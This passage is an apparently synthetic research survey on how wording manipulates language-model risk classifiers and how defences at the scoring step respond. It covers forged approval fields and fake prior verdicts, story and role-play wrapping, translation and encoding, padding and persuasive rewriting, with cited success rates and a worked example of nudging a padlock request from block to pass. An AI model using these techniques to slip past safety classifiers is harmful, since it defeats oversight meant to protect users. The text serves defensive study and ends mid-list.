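# Manipulating language models that rate risk, and defending the score

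## How a language model rates risk and how wording can lower the rating

A risk classifier is a language model that reads a text and rates how dangerous it is, using a label such as "unsafe", a probability, or a severity score. Companies use these models to screen what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Mail filters, code-review tools, and systems that decide whether an automated agent may run a command also use them. Software acts on the rating, often without a person reviewing it.

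The text being rated often comes from someone who benefits from a low rating, and the language model processes whatever that person wrote to influence it. The same request can therefore get a lower score if the sender claims a nobler purpose, spells words oddly, attributes the request to a fictional character, or says that someone has already checked it. How often this works varies considerably with the type of classifier.

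### What the classifiers return

The most familiar design is the large language model (LLM) judge, a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots, prompted to grade a text. The prompt can be elaborate. For example, *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge an expert-written rubric and asked it for a harm category, a risk score from 0 to 100 and a written rationale.

A language model returns its rating in prose, so the surrounding software has to extract the number, which is only something the model wrote. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, when they compared eight classifiers in October 2026. The way they accessed the language models used as judges did not give them the probabilities that a model assigns to words as it generates them. They instead asked each judge to write a probability in its answer, which they consider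 weaker evidence of confidence. The judges were also slow, with median response times of 4 to 24 seconds, but they can handle a wider range of evaluations. Spring (2026), which maintains a widely used Java framework, still recommends an LLM judge when an evaluation needs general knowledge, reasoning or a written explanation.

Developers train a guard model specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 outputs one of those two labels and, for unsafe text, the content categories that the text violates, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

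Behind a label of this kind there is usually a number. Before the model writes its answer it gives every candidate word a raw score. Ding and colleagues take the raw scores for "unsafe" (call it *u*) and "safe" (*s*) and convert them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Equal raw scores give a rating of 0.5, and a one-point lead for "unsafe" gives about 0.73. Two texts with the same label can therefore have ratings of 0.99 and 0.51, and a small change in wording is much more likely to change the label of the second.

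Some guard models rate a text without generating any text of their own. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one that can rate a text in a single pass for overall safety, 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of jailbreak, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. Commercial moderation services use different scales, so *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) had to convert their outputs to a common one. Microsoft's service returned whole numbers from 0 to 7 and Google's from 0 to 3, so a 3 was the maximum on Google's scale but below the middle of Microsoft's. Lakera's returned one of five verbal grades, and OpenAI's returned a continuous value between 0 and 1.

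The newest design is the typed decision model, which writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes a *state* (the case, as text or data) and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for every answer. The caller can change the possible answers with each request, whereas an ordinary classifier's labels are fixed in training. The company TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial model described this way, in September 2026. Microsoft followed within weeks with Microsoft-Decision-1, which *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes as a direct competitor. There are also open versions.

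*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes the three types of question that Jev takes. A Noul question has a yes-or-no answer and returns the probability of yes. A Choice question returns one of several named options, with a probability for each. A Score question returns a position on a scale of ordered levels. In Spring's example, one call answers a question of each type about a customer whose new headphones are silent on the left side and who wants a refund. The Noul question is whether the customer reports a defect. The Choice question is whether the message is about delivery, the product, the account or something else. The Score question is how satisfied the customer is, from unhappy to happy.

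A Choice answer also has a confidence, which Li and colleagues give as (n × p − 1) / (n − 1), where *n* is the number of options and *p* is the probability of the most likely one. With two options, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.6, and an even split gives zero.

TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev never makes type errors, meaning that its answer always has the requested form, and that it "can't" hallucinate. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that the guarantee about form follows from how the system constructs its output and is no evidence about the quality of the decision. A model that can only answer "safe" or "dangerous" will always give one of the two, but it may give the wrong one. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days after the release and found Jev's clearest gains in speed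 and cost. They found no sign that the typed format by itself makes answers more accurate than reading label probabilities off a comparable language model.

### From a score to an action

The simplest rule for turning a risk score into an action is a threshold. Ding and colleagues trained a guard model that returns a risk score from 0 to 100, and they set the threshold at 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A post that scores 45 therefore counts as unsafe on a strict or moderate platform and as safe on a loose one.

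Most real systems combine several numbers. TypeSafe publishes a recipe for screening chatbot messages, and Li and colleagues applied its strict version to Jev and to the LLM judges. Four yes-or-no questions ask whether the message attempts a jailbreak, seeks help with physical harm or lawbreaking, asks for a personal medical decision, or suggests that the sender may be considering self-harm. A fifth question rates from 0 to 3 how much harm could follow if the chatbot complied. The rules are then:

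- A probability of 0.70 or more triggers the action attached to that question. Jailbreaks and harmful requests lead to a block, medical questions to human review, and signs of self-harm to a support path.
- A probability of at least 0.35 sends the message to human review.
- A severity of 2 or more raises any review to a block.

Where several rules apply, support outranks block, block outranks review, and review outranks pass.

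In an invented example, someone asks a hardware shop's chatbot how to open the padlock on a storage unit rented in another person's name. The classifier gives the request a 0.72 probability of being harmful and a severity of 2.1, with the other three probabilities near zero. After the sender rewords the message, the classifier gives lower numbers.

| Harmful-request probability | Severity | Action |
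|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 2.1 | Block |
| 0.66 | 2.1 | Block (a review, raised by severity) |
| 0.72 | 1.9 | Block |
| 0.66 | 1.9 | Review |
| 0.34 | 1.9 | Pass |
| 0.34 | 2.1 | Pass |

Either small drop alone would leave the message blocked, because the other rule would still apply. When one number falls by 0.06 and the other by 0.2, the message goes to a reviewer instead of being blocked automatically, and the reviewer may be busy or may also find the new wording persuasive.

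The last row is stranger because a message passes however severe its rating once every probability is under 0.35. Severity can only raise a review to a block, so it has no effect on a message that isn't already due for review. At a severity of 2.1, lowering the highest probability from 0.36 to 0.34 moves a message straight from block to pass.

All this assumes that the numbers mean the same thing from one text to the next. Developers tune a threshold on sample texts to reach a given accuracy, and those samples tend to be clean. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of typed decision models, found that a threshold tuned on clean text no longer reached the promised accuracy on noisy text, and that a single typo could change a decision even when its probability was 0.9999.

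### Counting what gets through

Two rates describe how well a classifier performs when nobody is attacking it. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Under the policy above, any action other than pass counts as a flag. Flagging more cases tends to raise both rates, and a classifier that flags everything is useless because it can't separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

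The attack success rate is the share of cases correctly flagged without the attack that pass with it. Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 harmful messages. An attacker rewords all 100, and 20 of those 80 now pass, so the attack success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The 20 messages that the classifier missed from the start are excluded because the rewording didn't cause those misses. Including them would give 40 out of 100, or 40%, and would count the classifier's existing errors as successful attacks. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a collection of attacks on Jev, likewise includes only attacks on questions that the model answers correctly without them.

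Because of this restriction, the attack success rate should be reported with the detection rate. A classifier that flags 50 of 100 harmful messages and keeps all 50 ratings unchanged under attack has an attack success rate of zero, even though it misses half the harmful messages. Li and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the rating falls all the way to pass, so the padlock message, which dropped from block to review, would not count.

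### Four ways to lower a rating

The manipulations in the research literature fall fairly well into four kinds. A harmless example, a film forum that uses a classifier to flag posts that give away an ending, can illustrate them.

One kind reframes the purpose of a text or the criterion that applies to it. The poster argues that the twist comes ten minutes before the credits and so is not strictly part of the ending. This framing leaves the facts unchanged but alters how they bear on the question. Wang and colleagues study a pure form of framing, the fact-invariant comment, which argues about a case without stating any new facts about it. In one of their examples, Jev rates a sarcastic film review on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 4. After two outside comments describe the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys" as praise, the score rises from 0.50 (negative) to 2.01 (neutral).

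Another kind disguises the text. The poster gives away the ending in another language, misspells it on purpose, encodes it, or buries it in a long stretch of chat about the popcorn. A determined reader can still recover all of it.

A poster can also put a spoiler inside a story, such as a scene in which two friends leave the cinema and one complains about who turned out to be the murderer. The invented scene still spoils the actual film.

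The last technique is to add a false assurance to the classifier's input, claiming that the case is safe or has already been checked. Here, the poster falsely says that a moderator approved the post this morning. In software, the assurance may be a data field that looks like the output of an earlier safety check.

People combine these methods, for example by adding a note to a short story saying that a moderator has read it. Each method either gives the classifier a reason to rate the case as mild or hides the reasons to rate it as serious. A plain command, such as an order to answer "no spoiler", does neither, and current systems mostly ignore it. When Li and colleagues tested an order to disregard the question on chatbot requests, it got none of them past Jev or any of the five LLM judges. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement in which injected commands steered 1.8% of Jev's decisions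 to the attacker's target. The distinction is not always clear, though. Li and colleagues class a forged notice of approval as "direct injection", along with outright orders, although if it works at all, it works because the classifier treats it as true.

### What a defence can change at the scoring step

In the scoring step, the system computes an incoming text's risk score and compares it with its thresholds before acting on the text. A developer can intervene at this step without retraining anything, which is useful because many classifiers are available only as hosted services whose internals the customer cannot change.

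The system can change the input that the classifier sees, by decoding a disguised passage or leaving out remarks from strangers. It can change the question and spell out what counts as a yes. It can rate the text again with a second model, or with part of the text removed, and compare the results. It can change the rule that combines several answers into one. In the design of Zaratiana and colleagues, for instance, predicting any harm category for a user's message overrides a "safe" verdict. The system can also move a threshold, though lowering it causes more false alarms.

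A deployment can also escalate a case, which means sending it to a human reviewer instead of deciding it automatically. Li and colleagues consider a deployment that escalates every verdict with a confidence below 0.7. Escalation only helps if the doubtful cases reach a reviewer, and many of the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed do not report where low-confidence cases go.

The scoring step cannot supply missing facts. If the answer to the padlock question depends on whether the sender has the tenant's permission, rereading the message will not settle it. Nor does the scoring step correct a classifier's bad judgment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the defence they propose, which returns the decision that the model reaches on trusted material alone. If the model gets that material wrong, the defence returns the mistake. The scoring step also has no control over what a chatbot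 writes after a message has passed. The people who run the system decide how much risk to tolerate, and a threshold only records their decision. Any defence may also face an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works and revises the text in response.

There are four main views on why wording can lower a rating that should have stood, and each suggests a different remedy. The first is that loosely worded questions leave room to argue, so developers should write precise questions with explicit criteria. The second is that fiction, role-play and encoding hide the harm from the classifier, so the system should recover the plain request before scoring it. The third is that classifiers trust unverified claims of safety, and the remedy is to verify such claims or give them no weight. The fourth and broadest is that text from outsiders should not influence the score at all, and that a decision should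 stand only if the classifier reaches it without that text.

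## The view that unclear questions make risk scores easy to move

On this view, risk scores can be manipulated mainly because the question is unclear. Whether a classifier should rate a message as "risky" depends on what counts as a risk, how likely the harm has to be, and whether the sender's reasons matter, and the question leaves all three open. Framing works by suggesting answers to these open points, which it can do without contradicting anything in the message.

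Traffic law has a similar problem. A driver charged with reckless driving can argue that the road was empty and the night was clear, and a court has to weigh that. The same argument doesn't help a driver charged with going 80 in a 50 zone, because the speed limit applies even on an empty road. Lawyers call the first kind of law a standard and the second a rule. The remedy for risk scores would be to turn standards into rules by asking a narrow question, defining each possible answer, and fixing the threshold in advance.

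TypeSafe's moderation recipe partly does this by defining in writing each answer to its yes-or-no questions and each of the four severity levels. None of these definitions has an obvious place for a sender's good intentions. The model has to apply them literally for this to work, but it doesn't need to be suspicious. According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe's list of Jev's weaknesses includes answering a question exactly as written, though this should be a strength for a developer who writes good questions.

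### Eight systems under the same attacks

The main evidence for this view is the October 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues. They held the attack text and the decision policy constant, so that any difference in the results would come from the classifiers. Besides Jev, they tested five LLM judges: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.1 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They also tested two guard models from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 checks only for jailbreaks and for injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads.

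There were four tasks:

- **Input moderation** used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, under the strict version of TypeSafe's recipe.
- **Injection detection** asked whether the output of a software tool contained an instruction meant to change an AI assistant's behaviour.
- **Routing** asked whether the assistant should finish the user's task or take the action that an injected instruction demanded.
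- **Phishing detection** asked whether an email was "phishing" or "legitimate". The emails came from a public collection of 18,650 messages.

Li and colleagues call the first three tasks rule-based, because the answer depends on whether the text matches a listed hazard or contains an instruction. They call phishing detection judgment-based. No single feature makes an email phishing, so the classifier has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together.

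Each condition had 100 cases, and every system tested on a task received the same cases. The researchers wrote 50 attack variants in 13 families and made 64,478 calls in total. Their attacker could write the text under review but not the questions or the thresholds. Jev received that text as its state, while the LLM judges received the same content in a prompt that restated the questions. For injections and phishing, a probability of at least 0.5 counted as a flag. Because the guard models return only a label, Llama Guard 3 was tested only on injections and phishing, and Prompt Guard 2 only on injections.

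### Moderation and phishing

Without an attack, the six systems in the moderation task flagged 79% to 89% of the harmful requests. Li and colleagues then tried eight forgeries. Five added fields or messages to make a request look approved, and three imitated the output of an earlier safety check. None got a request past Jev. Of the flagged requests, the added fields or messages got up to 9% past GPT-6 Astra, and the imitated checks got 2% to 9% past the LLM judges. These judges' ordinary inconsistency may account for part of such low figures. Two of the forgeries raised Jev's estimate that the message was a jailbreak attempt, by 0.15 and 0.10.

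The zeros come from the 79 requests that Jev had originally flagged. With no successes in 79 attempts, the true success rate could still be almost 4% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the forgeries could occasionally work.

Appeals to a good purpose, such as claiming to be a researcher, got at most 6% of flagged requests past any system. Another set of attacks denied one hazard at a time, using the wording of the question about that hazard. Of these, only the denial of harm and lawbreaking got any requests past Jev, and it also got 6% through. The effect is small, but it shows a drawback of precise criteria, because an attacker who reads a published criterion knows exactly what to deny. The one much stronger attack limited the request to a general explanation and reversed over half of the GPT judges' blocks, though letting such a request through may not be an error.

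Attackers also had little success in the other rule-based tasks. All six systems detected 95% to 98% of the injections, and in the routing task none of them chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time.

The results for phishing detection were different. Jev flagged 62 of the 100 phishing emails before any attack. A forged result from a moderation check then got 12 of those 62 (19%) through, a forged verdict from an earlier screening stage got 15 (24%) through, and the two together got 18 (29%) through.

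| | Jev | GPT judges | GLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged, no attack | 79% | 79–81% | 81–89% |
| Phishing emails flagged, no attack | 62% | 61–64% | 77–81% |
| Flagged phishing emails that pass with both forgeries | 29% | 28–33% | 8–11% |
| All phishing emails flagged before and after both forgeries | about 44% | about 43–44% | about 69–75% |

The last row combines the two above it. With the forgeries added, Jev and the GPT judges kept their flags on fewer than half of the phishing emails.

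This fits the view, because the same forgeries failed against questions with written criteria and worked against a question that calls for an overall judgment. The GLM results are harder to reconcile with it. All six systems answered the same phishing question with the same threshold, so the question's wording can't explain why the GLM judges lost only about a third as large a share of their flagged emails as the others did. Jev's structured input, which Li and colleagues describe as a weakness on this task, can't explain the difference either, because the GPT judges received the forged fields as ordinary text and did about as badly as Jev.

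### Why a stated verdict works better than a claim of authority

In tests by Li and colleagues, forged fields that stated a verdict on the email got more of Jev's flagged emails through than fields or messages that only claimed authority, such as approval by an administrator. A field marking the email as not spam got 10% through, and one reporting no threat got 13% through, compared with 3% to 5% for claims of authority.

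The likely reason is that a verdict directly answers the question the classifier was given. Jev has to choose between "phishing" and "legitimate", so a field that calls the email legitimate would, if true, be good evidence for that label. A note that an administrator approved the email identifies who checked it but gives less information about what they found. When the classifier has to weigh many cues, a verdict adds an unusually direct one. In moderation, the request itself is usually enough to decide the classification, because a message that asks for help breaking the law still asks for it, whatever an earlier check concluded.

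Other people's verdicts also influence typed models even without an attacker. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) covers tasks that have no strict criterion, such as choosing the better of two texts. Reader endorsements moved every model towards the endorsed text on every task, and feedback from readers or a previous judge raised scores in every configuration.

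The difference between forged verdicts and claims of authority isn't clear-cut, however, since 10% is six emails and 5% is three. In a further test by Li and colleagues, a forged verdict labelled as coming from an earlier check got only 5% of emails through, no better than the claims of authority. A verdict under a field name resembling Jev's own output got 18% through. So the field's name seems to matter as well as its content.

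### One sentence with opposite effects

Li and colleagues produced the largest effect in the comparison without forging any data. They added a sentence describing the email as a training example, and Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, about 32 of 52. The LLM judges missed between 0% and 28% of the ones they had caught, and Jev missed none.

The same statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, raising the share of injections it flagged in the injection task from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to find injections treats a remark about its input as a sign of an attack. If so, the model would flag more texts without necessarily becoming more accurate, because flagging every text that contains such a remark would produce the same increase.

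Unclear wording does not explain this result well, because Jev had the same loose question when the forged verdicts moved its score and when the training-example sentence did not. What a model learned to treat as evidence during training seems to matter at least as much as how the developer words the question.

### Explicit criteria and extra questions

Li and colleagues suggest two defences that fit this view, but they tested neither. A developer could write criteria that list the known tricks, including forged earlier verdicts, and could also add a question about whether a harmful request is wrapped in a request for a harmless-looking answer.

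Their moderation results are weak evidence that the extra question helps. The two forgeries that backfired did so by raising the answer to the recipe's jailbreak question. The phishing task had no question about tampering, so a forged field could lower the one score that mattered without raising another.

Li and colleagues also did not split the phishing question into narrower checks, such as whether the sender's address belongs to the company named in the email or whether the message asks for a password. Doing so and then repeating the forgeries would be the most direct test of the view.

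Splitting questions has helped a little elsewhere. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that when typed decision models were tested as judges, changes that should not matter sometimes flipped their verdicts. Asking one question per criterion lowered the odds of a flip by 21% at the same level of confidence. If 20% of verdicts flipped without splitting, about 16.5% would flip with it.

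Better criteria can also raise accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), an LLM judge with a safety rubric written for each prompt matched human labels on 95.3% of 236 chatbot responses, compared with 87.3% for the same judge with a generic safety prompt. The gain is large, but a live filter receives messages that nobody has written a rubric for.

Adding a fixed set of definitions around every question takes less work, but its benefits vary. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that doing so raised Jev's accuracy by 10.7 points on RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers, but by only 1.0 point on HealthBench, which covers medical conversations. Accuracy rose on 5 of the 34 criteria in the HealthBench test, fell on 9 and stayed the same on 20. The biggest losses were measured on 13 or fewer cases each, so they may be partly chance, but clearer wording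 evidently doesn't help everywhere.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A fuller version of the remedy gives the classifier the operator's entire written policy and asks it to apply the rules. OpenAI released two models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier, and for uses where good labels matter more than speed.

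OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports modest accuracy. The models had to apply several policies to each text at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose models OpenAI built them from scored about 32%, so the extra training helped. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy alone.

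None of those classification tests involved manipulation. The closest evidence comes from testing the models as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. In that test, a user tries to make the model break an instruction from the operator. The larger policy-reading model passed 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model it came from, and the smaller one passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9%. At least in that setting, training a model to apply written policies did not make it better at resisting users' attempts to override its instructions.

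*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where models go wrong when they apply a written policy. It pairs 1,000 conversations with three policies each and asks models to list every rule that the conversation broke. Policies at the first level contain rules that stand alone. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in invented concepts so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. GPT-5.5 found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

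Asking about one rule at a time helped the OpenAI safeguard models a lot. The larger one rose from 23.6% to 52.4% on a score that gives credit for near matches, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. Some of the improvement came from Zhang and colleagues sorting out in advance which parts of the policy were relevant to each rule. Still, the results are decent support for asking narrow questions, especially with smaller models.

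The errors they found are less encouraging. Models often matched keywords without checking who had said something or whether the speaker had denied it. When a policy had exceptions, models tended to rely on one phrase that resembled the exception and miss the context that ruled it out. In one test conversation, a user's deadline and pressure from an editor trigger an exception that waives the ordinary rule, and anyone can claim to have a deadline. A longer and more explicit policy may therefore give senders more ways to change the score through framing, if its exceptions depend on circumstances that only the sender can report. Zhang and colleagues measured mistakes, not attacks, so how often this would work is unknown.

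### Whether clarity is what made the difference

Much of the support for this view comes from comparing moderation with phishing, but those two tasks differ in more than how clear their questions are. Li and colleagues tested only one judgment-based task, on one collection of English emails, and they acknowledge this limitation.

The two tasks also had different criteria for a successful attack. A moderation request passed only if all four hazard probabilities fell below 0.35, while a phishing email passed if a single probability fell below 0.5. The moderation requests were also blatant, and only 5 of the 79 that Jev blocked were within 0.2 of the blocking threshold. An attack that lowered the probabilities by the same amount in both tasks would therefore succeed more often on phishing, even if the two questions were equally clear. These differences could explain a good part of the gap, but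 not all of it, because two of the forgeries raised Jev's jailbreak probability.

Bad arguments can also change a model's answer to a clear question. In one *JevAdvBench* example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can create per day, and the correct option is the one about limits. Jev chose it with full confidence, but after the researchers added a bad argument for the option about account balances, Jev chose that option with a confidence of at least 0.96. Across *JevAdvBench*, flawed arguments containing no command flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions, after a search that revised the arguments in response to Jev's answers. Attack methods ranked in the same order for yes-or-no, option and score questions.

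One of these arguments also worked against a moderation filter built with Agentgateway, an open-source program that sits between users and a chatbot. The filter rejects any request with a jailbreak score of 2 or more. The argument lowered the score of a known jailbreak from 2.5 to below 1.9, and the request went through. Li and colleagues mostly used fixed attack texts, which may be why Jev looked so much stronger in their moderation task.

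### Models that follow the name of an option

The remedy also depends on the classifier using the definitions a developer writes. In a Choice question, each option has a short name and a definition. Sun and colleagues, in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested whether a model follows the name or the definition when they conflict. They took 1,200 two-option questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and the logs of AI agents, and swapped the two options' definitions. In a question about whether a person should inspect an agent's work, "yes" then meant that no human attention was needed. The input included the new definitions, so a model that followed them would choose the opposite name and reach the same decision as before.

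Jev changed its decision on 32.5% of the questions. When the options were called 0 and 1, the same swap changed only 2.1%, and repeating an identical request changed at most 1.3%. Laya, an open typed model, changed 76.9% of its decisions with "yes" and "no" and 6.5% with 0 and 1. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites another study, by Rafe and Das, in which a similar swap changed half or more of Jev's answers to questions that decide whether an action may go ahead.

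A careful definition is useful only if the model follows it over the ordinary meaning of the name, though no sensible developer would go as far as defining "yes" as no. For example, a company might define "phishing" to include polite emails with no links that ask for a change of bank details. A model that relies on the name may still look for urgent emails with suspicious links.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) traced the effect in open models to the presence of option names in the model's input. Laya's software gives the model each option's name followed by its definition. Another open model, Von, receives only the definitions, and its software uses the names to report the answer. Removing the names from Laya's input, without changing the model, made its answers independent of them. Adding names to Von's input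 created the problem, and its accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell from 85% to 23% when the names contradicted the definitions.

When the options kept their names, the definitions sometimes added almost nothing. Azizi and colleagues deleted every definition from one version of Laya's requests, and Laya's accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed at about 85%. They then tested Laya on support-ticket rules that appeared only in the definitions. Calling the options A and B instead of "escalate" and "hold" raised accuracy from 74% to 89%. They did not test Jev, whose internal workings are closed, so the cause may be different in Jev.

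Both studies recommend neutral names where the definition states the rule, but these names can lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues replaced the names with letters in questions with three to sixteen options, Laya's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. Score questions, including the severity question in TypeSafe's recipe, can't use neutral names because the description of each level is also its name.

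A developer can check whether the names of the options affect the decision by asking the same question twice and changing only the names. If the probabilities differ by more than the model's normal variation, the names are having an effect. The options' definitions can also affect the decision. In an early version of their test, Azizi and colleagues gave one option a specific rule and defined the other as "none of the above applies", and models leaned towards the option with the specific rule.

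*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites work by Lim and colleagues showing that LLM safety judges also remain sensitive to how a rubric is phrased. Among the typed models that Azizi and colleagues tested, even Von, which ignored names completely, failed to account for the word "not" in yes-or-no questions. A developer who asks whether a message is *not* a jailbreak attempt may get the probability that it is one.

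## The view that fiction, role-play and encoding hide the harm from the classifier

A precise question only helps if the classifier finds the part of the text that the question is about. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a message seeks help opening someone else's lock, and the message is a three-page story in which a retired locksmith teaches a grandchild the trade. The correct answer is yes, but the request is one line of dialogue near the end. If most successful manipulation works this way, the harmful request is still there in full, and the classifier gives a low score because it is mostly rating the story. The remedy is to recover the plain request and score that.

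The best argument for this remedy is that a disguise has to be reversible. A chatbot has to understand a request to answer it usefully, and another model of similar ability should be able to understand it first. Heavy disguise also makes the chatbot's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other.

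Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, offer a simple mathematical model of how wrapping works. They divide a request into a goal, which is what the sender wants done, and a framing, which is how the sender presents it. The language model weighs several considerations and complies if the total exceeds a threshold:

total = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each *v* is the benefit minus the penalty of carrying out the goal, on one consideration. Each *w* is the weight that the framing gives to that consideration. In an invented example, answering the locksmith request is worth +2 for the information and −3 for the possible harm, and the threshold is 0. A plain request might weight these at 0.3 and 0.7, for a total of 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5, so the model refuses. The story might reverse the weights, for a total of 1.4 − 0.9 = +0.5, so the model complies.

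In this model, the harm is still −3 after the rewording but counts for less, so it isn't hidden. It matters whether classifiers in practice miss the harm or detect it and discount it, because the first problem requires better detection, which may not fix the second.

### Stories and persuasive arguments

There is some evidence that stories hide harm from classifiers, but it is thin. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a selection of errors made by their guard model, GLiGuard. Several of the harmful prompts it missed put the request inside an elaborate fictional narrative or a role-play persona, and the researchers suggest that the length and sophistication of the narrative made the harm harder to detect. They don't count these cases or compare them with plain versions of the same requests, and some of the errors depend on disputable safety labels. Other missed prompts contained no story, including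 some that asked for persuasive misinformation as if it were an ordinary writing job.

GLiGuard also flagged harmless remarks because they contained one alarming word. A model that relies heavily on vocabulary would probably miss a harmful request in a story, because most of the story's words are harmless.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used 750 harmful requests that a persuasive argument presents as legitimate, and had plain versions to compare them with. They checked the requests with Llama Guard 3 and with Latent Guard, which looks for signs of harm in a chatbot's internal activity. Latent Guard ran twice, at the end of the request and just before the reply. Llama-3-8B answered 366 requests that passed all three checks, Gemma-3-12B answered 411 and Qwen3-8B answered 568. These counts are between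 49% and 76% of the set.

These counts overstate the harm. Mishra and colleagues treated a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. When they had another language model read 45 such replies to persuasive requests, it judged that only four gave harmful help. The checks still missed the requests, but the chatbots often hedged, gave a sanitised answer or refused in other words.

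Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. However, it still ranked these requests above ordinary harmless ones almost as reliably as before. The probability that a random harmful request outranked a random harmless one fell by at most 0.03. The argument had lowered the scores below the threshold, but not into the range of ordinary harmless requests. If it had hidden the harm, the two groups should have become hard to tell apart.

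Jev had a similar problem. Mishra and colleagues found that it ranked reworded requests better than any other system they tested, but persuasive rewriting still reversed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form. This effect was much larger than that of the appeals to a good purpose that Li and colleagues tested. Those appeals left the wording of a blatant request unchanged, whereas persuasive rewriting makes the whole request part of the argument.

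If harmful requests still score above harmless ones, lowering the threshold could catch more of them, but it can also cause many false alarms. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 at a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless requests. At that threshold, it flagged 37% of harmless requests that contained alarming words or jailbreak-style wrapping.

The study also tested directly whether classifiers can separate a request from its wrapping, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in the same style of jailbreak wrapping. Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of the harmful requests and flagged 7% of the harmless ones. Latent Guard's first reading did little better than guessing. Jev missed 11% and flagged 5%, without anyone rewriting the requests for it. Recovering the plain request therefore helps some classifiers much more than others. Jev's main weakness in this study was persuasion.

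### Translation, encoding and padding

Changing the language or lettering of a request had only a modest effect in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Translation into Chinese got 8% to 14% of flagged requests past Jev and the five LLM judges, and the differences between systems were small enough to be chance. Of the other encodings, Jev did worst on a standard computer encoding (10%) and on digits in place of letters (9%), while lookalike letters from another alphabet got no requests past it.

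In Li and colleagues' first attempt at this test, the LLM judges seemed to miss 23% to 38% of the translated requests, compared with 8% for Jev. But the model doing the translating had silently refused 43% of the requests, and the gap disappeared once the researchers had complete translations. The same problem could affect any defence that asks a language model to restate a harmful request.

Chatbots' refusals also suggest that arguments are more effective than surface changes. Across the 15 chatbots that Mishra and colleagues studied, the median refusal rate was 94% for ordinary harmful requests, 65% for those with slang, dialect, misspellings or similar changes, and 5% for persuasive ones.

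Li and colleagues also tested padding, which buries a request in harmless text. They added 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before, after or around the request. This got at most 5% of flagged requests past any of the six systems.

However, the padding test is inconclusive because the requests were too blatant to show what padding does to a borderline one. Padding should matter most when a request is only just above the blocking threshold, and few of the JailbreakBench requests were that close. Li and colleagues therefore added a second set of short, blunt questions, which they expected to be closer to the threshold, but Jev scored them an average of 0.87 above it, compared with 0.71 for the original set.

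The padding was also a repeated paragraph unrelated to the request. A story makes the request part of the plot, so this result doesn't rule out the dilution that Zaratiana and colleagues suspected.

### Rewriting a request before scoring it

Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-Guard*, built the remedy in its most literal form. SRD-Guard sits between the user and a chatbot and handles each message in five steps:

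1. A language model writes five plainer versions of the message. Its instructions are to keep the sender's actual aim, add no new aims and not soften a harmful one. It can keep context that is a real part of the request.
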